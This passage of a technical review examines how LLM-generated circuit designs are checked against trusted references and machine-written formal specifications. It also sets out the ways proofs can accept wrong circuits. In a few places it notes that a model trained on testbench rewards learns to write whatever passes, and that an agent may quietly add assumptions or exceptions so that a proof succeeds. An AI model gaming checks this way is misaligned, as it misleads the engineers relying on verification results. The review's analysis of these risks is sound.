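4. If the comparison fails, a language model receives the error and writes a patch, and the comparison runs again. For a syntax error, the model sees the surrounding lines. For a counterexample, it sees a shortened report with just the function and the signals that disagree.

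The system allows up to 20 repairs. GPT-4.1 makes the first five, and GPT-5 takes over if the problem persists.

Li and colleagues took some of their test designs from the 16-bit operations in Berkeley SoftFloat, an established C library for floating-point arithmetic. The rest came from HiFloat8, an 8-bit number format for AI chips, for which they wrote the C reference by hand. SoftFloat therefore comes closer to the ideal of a reference that others already trusted. The researchers also wrote the specifications for both sets.

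They ran the system 20 times on each module. The results for the complete operations were:

| Operation | Passed at first attempt | Passed within 20 repairs | Average lines of RTL, with dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | 65% | 100% | 1,130 |
| 16-bit subtraction | 90% | 100% | 1,128 |
| 16-bit multiplication | 15% | 95% | 566 |
| 16-bit rounding to an integer | 80% | 100% | 210 |
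| 16-bit "less than or equal" | 50% | 95% | 62 |
| HiFloat8 addition | 70% | 100% | 818 |
| HiFloat8 addition, with registers | 20% | 70% | 982 |
| HiFloat8 multiplication | 95% | 100% | 684 |
| HiFloat8 multiplication, with registers | 60% | 80% | 757 |

The table understates the difficulty of addition, because each run for a top-level module began with all its dependencies already proved. One of these dependencies, a function that subtracts magnitudes, passed on the first attempt in 5% of runs and eventually in 95%. Another, which adds magnitudes, eventually passed in 85%. Li and colleagues multiply such rates to score a complete design, which gives about 81% for the 16-bit adder. Across all 23 modules, 227 of 460 runs passed on the first attempt and 442 eventually passed.

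Both the splitting and the counterexamples helped. When the model had to write the whole 16-bit adder at once, no run succeeded within 30 repairs. On a function that normalises HiFloat8 numbers, the final success rate fell from 95% to 55% when the model learned only that the check had failed, without a counterexample.

The success rates measure how much effort the method takes. They matter less for whether an accepted circuit is right, because a failed run produces no proof and its output can be discarded. The method's advantage over simulation also varies between the designs. A simulator can try all 65,536 pairs of inputs to an 8-bit adder without registers. A 16-bit adder has about 4.3 billion pairs for each rounding mode, and trying them all is still feasible on a fast machine.

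Functional equivalence also doesn't cover size or speed. The generated HiFloat8 multiplier took up 37% more area than an engineer's version and was 85% slower. For the 16-bit multiplier, the generated version was 21% larger and 42% slower. Li and colleagues suggest that engineers start from the proved circuit and optimise it, repeating the proof after each change.

### The harness is still machine-written

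People supplied the C reference in FormalRTL, but a language model wrote the harness, which determines which inputs the proof covers and which outputs it compares. An assumption that neither input is NaN, for instance, would exclude the case in which HW-CBMC found ARM's fault. SoftFloat records exceptions such as overflow in a global variable, so a harness that compares only the returned numbers leaves those flags unchecked.

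Timing is the weakest point. The C function contains no information about cycles, so the model takes the number of cycles from the written specification and uses it in both the RTL and the harness. If the specification requires three cycles and the model misinterprets this as four, the circuit and the harness will both use four and the proof will succeed. The timing check therefore still depends on the model's interpretation of ordinary language, even though the reference is sound.

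Li and colleagues show the model a few example harnesses to help it get the structure right, but they describe no separate review of the harnesses it writes. Such a review wouldn't take much work, because a harness is far shorter than the circuit. The harness for the top-level function matters most, since the tool may catch an error in a lower-level one when it compares the complete design. An engineer could write the top-level harness by hand before the model starts.

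When the reference is also RTL with the same inputs and outputs, a fixed script can pair the signals by name, so a model doesn't need to write a harness.

### How far testbench scores and proofs can differ

*NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) used such a script to compare testbench results with equivalence results. Its designs came from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that lets people have small circuits manufactured together. In each task, a language model had to replace one module that was removed from a design, given the rest of the design. The original module served as the reference. The benchmark has 1,114 tasks, averaging 118 lines each.

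For the three models in this part of the study, the testbenches that came with the projects accepted 95–97% of the generated code that was valid Verilog. Equivalence checking with Yosys accepted only 25–27% of the valid code from the four largest models. Qwen3-Coder, the best of 11 open models, wrote valid Verilog in 86.8% of attempts and passed the equivalence check in 23.4%. Newer models would probably score higher, but the testbenches would still miss the same errors.

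The gap exists because many Tiny Tapeout testbenches evidently checked little more than that the circuit ran. A typical one covered about 67% of the code and contained one assertion. Only about 26% both had more than one assertion and reached 80% coverage.

These figures don't necessarily apply to every score based on simulation. On CVDP, the benchmark of fairly realistic tasks from the first section, more than half of the valid code failed the testbenches, so those tests do catch a lot of faulty code. NotSoTiny shows how misleading a poor testbench can be, and that a high pass rate alone doesn't show whether the testbench is poor.

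The equivalence scores may understate how well the models did. The models had no written requirement and had to infer what the missing module did from the modules around it, so some rejected answers may have been reasonable designs that differed from the original. A failed induction can also mean only that the tool found no proof, as with the binary and one-hot counters, so some rejected modules may have been correct.

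Before testing any models, Ghorab and colleagues compared each reference with an exact copy of itself. Only 1,114 of 3,062 references passed, and they dropped the rest from the benchmark. Intel's engineers had seen a similar effect with registers that have no reset. A fixed script evidently can't handle most of these designs, and those left in the benchmark may be easier to verify.

A pass may also be wrong. Ghorab and colleagues say their induction begins with a check from reset, but the command they used, `equiv_induct`, lacks that base case according to its documentation. The outputs might therefore still differ from the start.

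Simulation is still the usual way to score models. *VeriInteresting*, by Collini, Hennessee and colleagues (2026), uses testbenches for VerilogEval v2 and equivalence checking for VeriThoughts. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (November 2026) tested its method on four benchmarks, and only one, ChipVerilog, included an equivalence check in its scoring.

The choice of check also affects training. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data had to pass "equivalence checking", in which newly generated Verilog had to match the original code the task came from. But an automatically generated testbench compared the two, so a match showed only that they agreed on the tested inputs. Li and colleagues later described this as feedback from an equivalence checking tool, which a reader could easily take to mean a proof.

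If such a check supplies the reward in training, the model learns to write whatever passes. Collini and colleagues found some signs that the choice of check matters. One family of models, trained with testbench feedback, improved more consistently with size on the testbench benchmark. Another, trained on formally verified examples, ranked near the top of the open models on the equivalence benchmark. But the two benchmarks contain different problems, so the type of check may not fully explain these results.

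### An old circuit as the reference

Optimisation suits this kind of checking because the circuit to be improved already exists and can serve as the reference. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaEvolve had rewritten part of an arithmetic circuit for the matrix-multiplication unit of a TPU, Google's own AI chip. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found a simple change to the Verilog that removed unnecessary bits.

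*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's general method. A person supplies instructions, a working program and an evaluator that scores new versions. Language models propose changes, the evaluator runs and ranks the new versions, and the best correct ones go into a database from which the next round starts. The search will favour any version that scores well, so the quality of the result depends on the evaluator.

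An old circuit makes a good reference for this kind of change. For example, two 8-bit numbers add up to at most 510, which fits in nine bits. If the old circuit carries the sum on ten wires, the tenth is always 0. Removing it leaves every output unchanged, and an equivalence checker can prove that without a description of the circuit's purpose. The evidence people have gathered about the old circuit then applies to the new one.

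If the ninth bit is also unnecessary, but only because the neighbouring circuit never sends numbers above 100, the proof has to assume that limit. Google DeepMind said TPU designers had confirmed the change was correct, but described the checks only in general terms. It also said synthesis tools had found the same saving independently, so the practical gain from this change was modest.

### A simulator as the reference for a processor

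Verkor's agent Design Conductor produced the processor VerCore from a 219-word requirement, which included comparing VerCore with a different kind of reference, a simulator called Spike. Spike executes programs for RISC-V, an open instruction set, one instruction at a time and can record the effects on registers and memory. People had written it independently of VerCore.

The agent built a testbench that ran a program on the processor and compared its register contents and memory accesses with Spike's. According to Krishna and colleagues, it did this for many programs, including the hash function MD5 and the benchmark CoreMark. The comparison exposed several faults, including one in which the processor executed an instruction after a jump that it should have discarded. The processor wrote to register 5, while Spike's record showed a write to register 2. Because the agent knew exactly where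 the two records differed, it could trace the error to the logic that clears the pipeline.

The agent compared VerCore with Spike only on particular programs, so even with a trusted reference, the result isn't a proof and has the limits of any simulation. Krishna and colleagues describe no formal equivalence check. The agent also wrote the testbench, so the testbench is in much the same position as the harness in FormalRTL. It is unlikely to err in Spike's favour, but it could compare too little or leave out the programs that matter.

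Nobody had manufactured VerCore when TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* described it. Its layout uses ASAP7, an academic kit that models a 7-nanometre process. In July 2026 Embedder and Verkor (2026) announced that a version was "fully operational" on an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can reconfigure. The clock rate of 1.48 GHz still came from simulation. The companies did not say in the announcement which programs the FPGA version ran or how anyone checked the results, so it adds only a little evidence that the design is correct.

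Others can now repeat this sort of project with modest resources. *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* describes how Hsu, who has no institutional affiliation, took a similar processor through RTL, verification and layout on one workstation with a consumer AI subscription. The paper lists Spike among its keywords. A shared, public reference is particularly valuable to someone without a verification team to write one.

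### What a reference fixes and what it leaves open

An exact comparison requires a circuit to match every visible detail of the reference, even details that don't matter. RISC-V's register 0 always contains zero, and writes to it have no effect, so a processor may switch its write signal on or off for such instructions. VerCore's design proposal switches it off, with the stated reason that the comparison with Spike would otherwise show extra writes. The agent made this choice to suit the checker, though it was harmless in this case.

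The IEEE 754 floating-point standard allows a similar freedom. NaN values can carry extra bits, and when both inputs are NaN, the standard doesn't specify which input's bits the result should keep. SoftFloat has to make a choice, and a circuit that chooses differently fails an exact comparison even though it satisfies the standard. This makes the ARM fault harder to judge. Mukherjee and colleagues call it a bug, but they don't give the two outputs, so a reader can't tell whether the difference would have mattered to anyone.

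Engineers can relax the comparison, for example by treating any two NaN values as equal. Each such exception requires someone to judge which differences matter. If a model writes exceptions to remove awkward counterexamples, it may also remove one that reveals a real bug.

Other requirements are missing from the reference. Spike defines what an instruction does but not how long VerCore may take to execute it. Krishna and colleagues had to add a limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction to the requirement, because without it the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. They also asked for a clock speed of 1.6 GHz and got 1.48 GHz. Comparing the processor with Spike would not have revealed either problem.

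Exact agreement with a reference is sometimes the wrong aim. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) asked a newer version of the agent to build VerTQ, an accelerator for TurboQuant, which compresses the data that language models store while they generate text. Google had announced TurboQuant in March 2026, and the team knew of no existing hardware for it. A software version did exist, and the team told the agent to verify the circuit against it.

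VerTQ uses lower precision in places to save hardware, so its results differ slightly from those of the software reference. The agent had to trace each discrepancy to its cause. Most came from reasonable trade-offs between accuracy and hardware use, but one came from a design fault. A circuit that computes exponentials used a polynomial whose error was too large for some inputs. Both kinds of discrepancy first appear as a small mismatch between two numbers. A tolerance can separate them only if somebody has decided how much error is acceptable, and the software reference doesn't specify that.

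The test was also small. Because computing power was limited, the agent ran all 36 layers of a language model but used a context of only 64 tokens (pieces of text), whereas realistic use might involve 32,000.

In another project from the same paper, Krishna and colleagues asked the agent for a 32-bit floating-point adder that was allowed to treat extremely small numbers as zero. The agent used NumPy, a widely used Python library, to write its own reference model of the expected behaviour, then tested the circuit on 918,000 pairs of inputs. NumPy is well tested, but the agent's adaptation of it needs checking too. A formal comparison would have been a good choice here, since HW-CBMC took 41 seconds to check a single-precision adder in 2016.

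Some people in the industry objected that the models behind Design Conductor may have seen public RISC-V processors in training. Krishna and colleagues call this objection specious, but it matters for predicting how well the agent would do on an unfamiliar design, for which VerTQ is better evidence than VerCore. It matters much less for judging whether a particular circuit is correct, since a proof against a trusted reference holds whether the model invented the RTL or copied it.

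Many new circuits have no existing reference. An arbiter that shares a bus among several processors, for example, has to follow rules about waiting and priority that a C function doesn't naturally express. Li and colleagues limited FormalRTL to circuits that mainly compute and left control logic for later. A team can write a reference for such a circuit, but writing it is a design job in itself. By May 2026, Krishna and colleagues were advertising an agent that could develop its own specifications from a short concept, and they named human review as the main bottleneck.

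## What a proof against a machine-written specification establishes

When a new circuit has no trusted reference, a team can ask a language model to turn the written requirement into a formal specification, a step called autoformalisation, and then prove the circuit against this intermediate specification. The proof is as rigorous as one against a trusted reference, but it supports a weaker conclusion because the specification is as untried as the circuit and often comes from the same model.

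### What the tool proves and what people need

A trace records every input and output at each clock tick of one run. A circuit corresponds to the set of traces it can produce, a specification to the set it allows, and intent to the set that the people who want the circuit would accept.

Let R be the traces of the RTL, S the traces that the specification allows, and A the traces whose inputs satisfy the tool's assumptions. A successful proof about the RTL establishes this:

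```
R ∩ A ⊆ S
```

In words, as long as the inputs satisfy the assumptions, the circuit does only what the specification allows. *Reconciling Verified-Circuit Development and Verilog Development* (Lööw, 2022) defines correctness in much the same way, calling a circuit correct if every behaviour it can show satisfies a predicate called Spec. There, users write Spec themselves to state what they mean by "correct".

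Someone who relies on the circuit needs a different inclusion. Let I be the intended traces and U the traces whose inputs can occur in actual use:

```
R ∩ U ⊆ I
```

This conclusion follows from a proof only with four premises. In the list below, M is the set of traces of the version of the circuit that the tool examined. That version may be a description in another language, which a compiler later turns into RTL.

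1. The circuit meets the specification: M ∩ A ⊆ S.
2. The specification allows only intended behaviour: S ∩ A ⊆ I.
3. The assumptions hold in use: U ⊆ A.
4. The translation into RTL preserves meaning: R ⊆ M.

Any trace that the RTL can produce in use is also a trace of the source, because the translation preserves meaning, and the trace's inputs satisfy the assumptions. The trace is therefore in S by the proof, and so it is also in I. If the tool examined the RTL itself, M and R are the same and the translation premise is trivial.

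A specification is faithful if it allows only intended behaviour and forbids none of it. The argument needs only the first condition. Suppose the people who want the counter would accept either 0 or 1 after a simultaneous event and clear, but the specification requires 0. The tool will reject some good circuits, which wastes effort, but every circuit it accepts will still be acceptable to them.

The circuit can still be correct if the premise is false. A loose specification may allow bad behaviour that this particular circuit never shows, but then the proof doesn't establish that the circuit is correct.

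### What supports each premise

Tools support the first premise well, and language models have made such proofs much less work to produce. *CircuitProver* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses Lean to prove the correctness of circuits written in Chisel, a hardware language. The agent completed all 63 tasks in the paper's benchmark with Claude Opus 4.8, averaging about eight and a half minutes each, and 31 with the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

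Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step, has to accept each of these proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* still groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends the strictest check for them, a tool called comparator. Somebody first writes the theorem, without a proof, in a trusted file. Comparator then confirms that the submission proves exactly that theorem and uses only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it also runs several independently written kernels. The manual also notes that Lean can show that a statement has a proof but not that it is the intended statement. Comparator therefore can't protect against a wrong statement if the model that wrote the proof also wrote the trusted file.

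The assumptions about the circuit's inputs need support from outside the circuit, such as a proof about the neighbouring circuit that drives them. When the inputs come from a sensor, a button or another company's chip, the team has to rely on data sheets and measurements.

Agents can also make a proof rely more on this premise without anyone noticing. When a proof attempt fails, the agent in CircuitProver may add lemmas, strengthen invariants or adjust assumptions. New lemmas and invariants are harmless because Lean checks them. An extra assumption makes A smaller, so the proof becomes easier but U ⊆ A becomes harder to justify. A reviewer who learns only that Lean accepted the theorem can't tell whether the agent added assumptions.

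For the translation, a team can use a compiler that has been proved correct, or compare each output with its source. Current tools do this only in part.

No tool can establish the remaining premise, S ∩ A ⊆ I, because nobody has an exact description of intent. If the team writes one, that description is another specification, which may not match what people want either. Reading the specification, trying examples and asking the people concerned can make the premise more credible, but it still rests on their judgement.

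### A correct proof of the wrong counter

The request for the counter was "count events up to three, then hold; clear returns the count to zero". Suppose a model reads this as a request not to lose any events, so that an event on the clearing tick still counts. It might write this specification in Lean:

```lean
def next (count : Nat) (event clear : Bool) : Nat :=
  if clear then (if event then 1 else 0)
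  else if event then min (count + 1) 3
  else count
```

It then writes Verilog to match. The only change from the intended module is in the clear branch, where `count <= {1'b0, event_in}` replaces `count <= 2'd0`. A clear therefore sets the count to 1 if an event arrives on the same tick and to 0 otherwise.

The circuit meets the specification in all 16 cases, and any of the tools described earlier will prove it. But when event and clear arrive together, intent requires 0 and the circuit gives 1 in all four cases. The first premise is therefore true and the second is false. The tool hasn't made a mistake, and since the request fits both readings, the model hasn't clearly made one either.

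A short simulation could catch the error that the proof misses, if its expected values come from someone who knows what the counter is for. If each input is randomly high half the time, both are high on about a quarter of the ticks, and a ten-tick test will miss the error only about 6% of the time. The proof covers every input sequence but takes its expected values from the wrong specification, so a longer proof or a stronger solver wouldn't help.

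If the agent adds the assumption that event and clear never arrive together, the second premise becomes true, because the two readings agree on the remaining 12 cases. The argument then depends on whether the third premise is true.

The circuit and the specification are particularly likely to share a misreading when the model can see the circuit while writing the specification. In CircuitProver, the agent analyses the circuit's registers, reset conditions and outputs before it translates the written requirement into Lean. This helps it produce a statement that fits the circuit. But if the requirement doesn't make clear whether an event on the clearing tick counts, and the circuit counts it, the agent may assume that the requirement does too.

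Yang and colleagues also check their specifications by exhaustive simulation at small bit widths, using the same procedure they use to compare each Chisel circuit with its Lean translation. If the check compares the specification with the circuit, it can't expose a misreading that both share.

### Circuits, specifications and proofs in one language

*CKTFORMALIZER* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent of the same name that writes circuits directly in Lean instead of Verilog. Its hardware language, CktLean, extends an earlier one called Sparkle. In CktLean, a signal is a function that gives one value for each clock cycle, and a circuit turns input signals into output signals. The circuit, its specification and the proof that they agree can therefore all be written in ordinary Lean.

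The agent writes a circuit and repairs it until it compiles. A program then extracts SystemVerilog from the Lean source for simulation and physical design. The main experiments used GPT-5.6-sol, with up to 100 turns per problem. The agent received compiler errors but no test results, so it couldn't adjust its circuits to pass the tests.

Xiong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of correctness:

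- Structural correctness means that the description is well formed: bit widths match, ports have the right types, and every case has an outcome. Lean checks this when it compiles the circuit.
- Formal correctness means that Lean's kernel has accepted a proof that the circuit matches a formal specification, or another version of the circuit, under stated assumptions.
- Functional correctness means that the generated RTL does what the written requirement describes. The evidence comes from the benchmark's tests and from Yosys equivalence checks against the benchmark's own reference circuit.

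Formal correctness is the first of the four premises. The functional checks test the whole chain at once, including the translation, but they are reliable only to the extent that the tests and the reference circuit represent the requirement.

Structural correctness turned out to be much easier to achieve than functional correctness. The last column below gives the results of a comparison agent that used the same model and the same number of turns but wrote SystemVerilog directly:

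| Benchmark | Problems | CktFormalizer: compiled | CktFormalizer: passed simulation | Direct SystemVerilog: passed simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval | 156 | 99.4% | 83.3% | 94.2% |
| RTLLM | 50 | 98.0% | 68.0% | 74.0% |
| ResBench | 56 | 98.2% | 78.6% | 83.9% |
| CVDP (subset) | 168 | 91.1% | 40.5% | 50.0% |

Writing in Lean somewhat lowered accuracy on every benchmark, which may be partly because models are trained on far more Verilog than CktLean. The stricter language helped at synthesis, where every CktFormalizer design that had passed simulation also succeeded. On ResBench, only 57.4% of the comparison agent's passing designs could be synthesized, so although more of its designs passed simulation, CktFormalizer had more that passed both steps.

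Those experiments didn't involve proofs against specifications. For that, Xiong and colleagues ran a pilot on 30 VerilogEval problems. In one mode, the model wrote the circuit, the specification and the proof in a single attempt. In the other, it worked stepwise: it could ask Lean what remained to be proved and revise its work accordingly. In numbers of problems, the results were:

| Result | Single attempt | Stepwise |
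|---|---|---|
| Lean source compiled | 23 | 30 |
| Kernel accepted the proof | 16 | 19 |
| RTL passed simulation | 15 | 21 |
| Yosys found the RTL equivalent to the reference | 21 | 22 |

The stepwise mode produced proofs for only three more of the 30 problems than the single-attempt mode, so the pilot is weak evidence about how much the stepwise feedback helps. Simulation passes rose from 50% to 70%, but mostly because more designs compiled. Of the designs that compiled, 65% passed simulation in the single-attempt mode and 70% in the stepwise mode.

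Xiong and colleagues don't report how many of the proved designs also passed simulation, which would be the most useful figure for judging what a proof is worth. In the single-attempt mode, 23 designs compiled, 16 were proved and 15 passed simulation, so between one and eight of the proved designs didn't pass. In the stepwise mode, anywhere from 10 to all 19 of the proved designs could have passed. A reader therefore can't tell whether the proofs predicted correct behaviour.

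A proved design can also fail simulation for reasons other than an unfaithful specification. The translation into SystemVerilog might have changed the design's behaviour, or the test might be at fault. In the main experiments, one design failed only because the benchmark used inconsistent port names, so the simulation never ran.

The Yosys results suggest a similar problem. In the single-attempt mode, at least six designs matched the reference according to Yosys but failed simulation. Circuits that behave the same should get the same test result, so perhaps the test setup wrongly rejected some of these designs, or perhaps Yosys accepted some that didn't match the reference. Xiong and colleagues used `equiv_induct`, whose documentation warns that it doesn't check whether the outputs match at the start.

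A completed proof does not by itself establish that the formal specification captures the natural-language request, and an unfinished proof does not show that the circuit has a fault.

### From Lean to Verilog

The proofs in CktFormalizer cover the Lean source, but the factory receives a design derived from the SystemVerilog. Xiong and colleagues state that they have no proof that the translation from Lean to SystemVerilog preserves meaning. Using Yosys to check the SystemVerilog against a benchmark reference can catch a translation error, but a new circuit has no such reference.

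Translators do introduce errors. Xiong and colleagues found that the original Sparkle compiler could fail to track symbolic widths and collapse a vector of bits into a single bit, even when the source was well typed. Herklotz Grave (2024) reports that Vivado HLS, which turns C programs into circuits, produced incorrect designs for 1.2% of randomly generated programs. Random programs are a harsher test than normal use, but no proof about the C source would catch this kind of fault. Herklotz Grave responded with Vericert, a formally verified compiler for the same job.

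CktFormalizer uses an early version of Sparkle, 0.1.0. In January 2026 Sparkle's developer, Hashimoto (2026), in *Introduction*, called the project alpha-stage. Sparkle has since narrowed the gap between its source and the compiled circuit. According to Verilean's *Sparkle HDL*, version 0.2.1 can compile a circuit and, in the same step, prove that the result computes what the source does. Lean's kernel checks the proof. If the tool can't build a proof, it won't compile the circuit. In a test on an earlier revision, it produced proofs for 243 of 327 circuits. Most of the circuits it rejected had large arithmetic units, memories inside sub-modules or deep hierarchies.

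Each theorem covers Sparkle's internal representation of the circuit, but not the optimiser that runs afterwards, the printed SystemVerilog or the timing. Verilean lists a separate command that reads the printed SystemVerilog back in and proves it equivalent to the internal representation, which covers some of what the theorems leave out. Each theorem also assumes that the circuit starts in its declared initial state and that reset then stays low. For the event counter, the theorem would cover events and clears in any order but not a reset in the middle of a run.

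Lutsig is a verified synthesis tool that translates Verilog into a lower-level netlist. Lööw proved in the theorem prover HOL4 that any netlist Lutsig produces behaves only as the Verilog allows. A designer who has proved R ∩ A ⊆ S for the Verilog can combine the two theorems to obtain the same result for the netlist. The guarantee does not cover the placement and routing of the gates, and Lutsig accepts only a subset of Verilog.

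Verilog has two meanings in practice, one for simulators and one for synthesis tools, and they don't always agree. Lööw had to deal with this problem, which affects every proof about RTL. In an example from the old synthesis standard, a block reads a temporary variable before assigning it. A simulator uses the value left over from the previous run of the block, but a synthesis tool may build logic with no memory. Lööw reports that some commercial tools stop at such conflicts, some give a warning, and some silently produce a different circuit. Lutsig stops whenever the two meanings would differ for a block that describes combinational logic.

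*Rtl2lean* (Lyu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) translates in the opposite direction, from existing SystemVerilog into Lean, to prove things about the code. For six open-source designs, Lean accepted all 403 theorems the system generated. Only 45 were high-level properties, and the other 358 were supporting lemmas. Most of the lemmas describe what individual pieces of the code do, and some kinds would hold for almost any circuit. All 403 theorems are about the translated model, so they establish facts about the RTL only if the translator is correct.

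CircuitProver has the same dependence, and its translator was tested by running each Chisel circuit and its Lean version on every input at small bit widths. This is good evidence that the translation is correct at those widths, but the theorems cover all widths. The test would miss a translation error that appears only in wide circuits, and Lean would still accept the proof.

Of the premises that current tools leave unproven, this is the only one that more engineering can establish. Engineers can either prove the compiler correct once or run a separate equivalence check after each compilation. In both cases, the two things to compare are exact texts.

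### Requirements that the language cannot state

One VerilogEval problem requires eight one-bit registers with an asynchronous reset. Unlike a synchronous reset, which takes effect at the next clock tick, an asynchronous reset works immediately and doesn't need the clock, so it can also put a circuit into a known state before the clock is running.

CktFormalizer's answer compiled, passed its syntax checks and reached a finished layout. In simulation, its output differed from the expected output in 44 of 436 samples. The test included a hint that the reset should have been asynchronous.

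A proof would have had trouble detecting this, because CktLean's signals have one value per clock cycle and none in between. The language therefore cannot exactly express the requirement that registers clear as soon as reset rises, even between clock ticks. Xiong and colleagues confirm that asynchronous resets have no formal meaning in their framework.

The closest a careful writer could come to specifying asynchronous reset is to require the output to be 0 on every tick when reset is high. That would rule out the ordinary synchronous circuit, whose output changes one tick later. But it would still allow a wrong circuit that keeps its old contents and only forces the output to 0 while reset is high. If reset rises and falls between two ticks, a true asynchronous register ends up holding 0, while this circuit returns to its old value. Their outputs match at every tick until then, and the specification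 cannot express the pulse that makes them differ.

Reading the request more carefully would not make the second premise true in this case, because every specification the model could write in CktLean either allows some unintended behaviour or leaves the requirement out. A model that has to produce a specification anyway will tend to write a synchronous one, which the matching synchronous circuit then satisfies. Xiong and colleagues report the failed simulation for this problem and not a proof, but the method does not rule out a proof that the circuit satisfies such a specification.

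The example files available to the agent also encouraged this mistake. Two of the 13 Lean files contain an input named `areset`, a common name for an asynchronous reset, but apply it only at the clock tick. An agent that follows these examples will learn to treat asynchronous and synchronous resets as the same.

If the formal language divides each clock cycle into many smaller steps, reset can change between ticks and the requirement can be expressed, though the proof becomes harder. Even this more detailed model would leave out some of the physics. ZipCPU (2018) explains that an asynchronous reset can arrive at an awkward moment and push registers into a metastable state, in which the output is temporarily neither a clean 0 nor a clean 1. The whole design also has to leave reset on the same clock edge, so engineers synchronise the release of the signal with the clock. A model in which every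 wire is always 0 or 1 can't represent metastability, however small its time steps are.

Xiong and colleagues say that their formal model also doesn't cover interactions between several clocks, timing, or gate-level behaviour. Some requirements can't be expressed as a set of acceptable traces at all. One example is that nobody should be able to work out the secret key from how long the circuit takes. Each run may look harmless by itself, so a tool has to compare pairs of runs to check this requirement.

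A model that translates requirements would be more useful if it also listed the ones it couldn't express, much as Sparkle's verified compiler rejects circuits it can't handle. The team would then know which parts of the request need a simulation or some other check. But the model would have to detect the problem, and with the asynchronous reset the obvious translation looks natural.

### Whether a specification is easier to inspect than a circuit

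People can read the specification to check whether it matches what was intended. They don't have to read the RTL, because the tool has compared it with the specification, and they don't have to read the proof either. If the specification is short and clear, this check is manageable.

For arithmetic, a specification is often easier to check than the circuit it describes. One circuit in CircuitProver's benchmark is a carry-skip adder, which splits its operands into blocks and lets a carry bypass some of them to save time. The circuit is fairly intricate, and the proof needs several lemmas about blocks and carries, but the specification only has to state that the output is the sum of the two numbers and the incoming carry. Anyone who understands addition can check that statement, and the same theorem covers adders of every width.

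The advantage disappears for other kinds of circuit. Yang and colleagues give average line counts for their designs and specifications (the latter apparently in Lean):

| Type of circuit | Lines of Chisel | Lines of specification |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (34 tasks) | 50.2 | 32.6 |
| Control (9) | 45.0 | 63.3 |
| Memory (9) | 36.2 | 49.4 |
| Miscellaneous (11) | 27.3 | 27.8 |

Specifications for control and memory circuits were about 40% longer than the circuits. Chisel is more compact than Verilog, so the gap might be smaller with Verilog. The pattern still makes sense. A multiplier has a simple purpose and a complicated implementation, but a controller mostly consists of decisions about what to do in each situation, and a complete specification has to include them. The event counter's Lean specification and its Verilog, for example, are about equally long and have nearly the same structure.

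A specification can be shorter than the implementation when the implementation is heavily optimised. The multiplier in XiangShan, an open-source processor, takes 377 lines of Chisel, and its specification takes 146. XiangShan's divider has a specification longer than its implementation, at 110 lines to 73.

*HINT* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a different sort of text between the requirement and the RTL. The name stands for "hardware intent", which here means something narrower than what people want from a circuit. An agent writes a program in a restricted, C-like form that fixes the main design decisions: the interfaces, the stored state, the sequence of steps, and which pieces of hardware to share. It tests and corrects this program before writing RTL that follows the same decisions.

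This text isn't much shorter than the RTL, so someone checking the design by reading it would save little effort. It has 407 lines against the RTL's 550 for an encryption circuit from the benchmark RealBench, and 1,579 against 1,732 for an SD-card controller. For the largest design, a vector unit from an open-source graphics processor, it has 2,744 lines against 3,541, though the HINT version is longer in three of the unit's five blocks. The method still has advantages, because faults are easier to find before the RTL exists and the resulting circuits took up 5.0% to 26.2% less area than five manual designs.

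HINT also relies much less on proof than proof's place in the process might suggest. Cheng and colleagues used a formal equivalence checker for one 8-bit multiplier and accepted everything else after tests and simulation. The vector unit, for example, had to pass 48 directed and 500 random transactions. Those tests came from an existing design, and the agents that wrote the circuit couldn't change them. In that respect, the tests tie the circuit more closely to what was intended than a proof against a specification written by the same agent would, even though they cover only a sample of the inputs.

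Even a short specification is hard to check if the reader doesn't understand its language. Many hardware engineers can read C, but few can read Lean, and the people who know best what a circuit is for may read neither. A short theorem can also depend on long definitions elsewhere. The Lean Language Reference advises anyone in doubt about a theorem to examine every definition it refers to, including custom notation that can change what the text appears to mean.

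Readers can most easily judge the choices that a specification makes explicit. In the Lean specification for the counter, the line `if clear then (if event then 1 else 0)` shows what happens when `clear` and `event` arrive together. The person who asked for the counter may never have thought about that case, but can probably say what they want once they see the line. Readers are less likely to notice what is missing, such as a property or the asynchronous reset.

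A reader can miss a problem even in a one-line specification. Lööw demonstrates Lutsig on a moving-average filter, a circuit that outputs the average of the last four samples, and proves that it satisfies the usual formula, the sum of the four samples divided by 4. The theorem uses 8-bit modular arithmetic, as Lööw states, so the sum wraps around after 255. Four samples of 200 add up to 800, which wraps to 32, and the circuit outputs an average of 8. The specification is fine for a demonstration, or for a sensor whose readings never exceed 63. Someone who wanted to average larger readings could recognise the formula and approve it, though they would probably reject an average of 8 for four samples of 200.

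## How a generated specification can accept a wrong circuit

A machine-written specification can have several kinds of fault that let a wrong circuit be proved correct. It may leave out a requirement (omission). It may contain an assertion that every circuit satisfies (triviality), or one that holds only because the situation it describes never arises (vacuity). It may include an assumption that excludes inputs the circuit will receive in use. Or it may require something other than what the written requirement means (misreading). Tools can detect only some of these faults automatically.

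### Five faults, with examples

Suppose the whole specification of the event counter is `clear |=> count == 0`. A circuit whose count is always 0 satisfies it. The assertion is correct, so a reviewer can find the omission only by noticing that nothing in the specification concerns events.

A two-bit count can't be larger than 3, so the assertion `count <= 3` is trivial here, even though it looks like a sensible translation of "count events up to three". It holds for every circuit with a two-bit count, including one that counts backwards. It would be useful for a three-bit count.

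A trivial assertion can be much harder to spot. In *FVEval*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o for an assertion that data written to a queue is eventually read out. The model wrote `wr_push |-> ##[1:$] rd_pop`, which appears to require a read at some point after every write. But without the keyword `strong`, which the expert's version included, only a finite run can violate such an assertion in SystemVerilog. No finite run can violate a liveness property like this one, because the read could still come later, so a queue that never released its data would pass.

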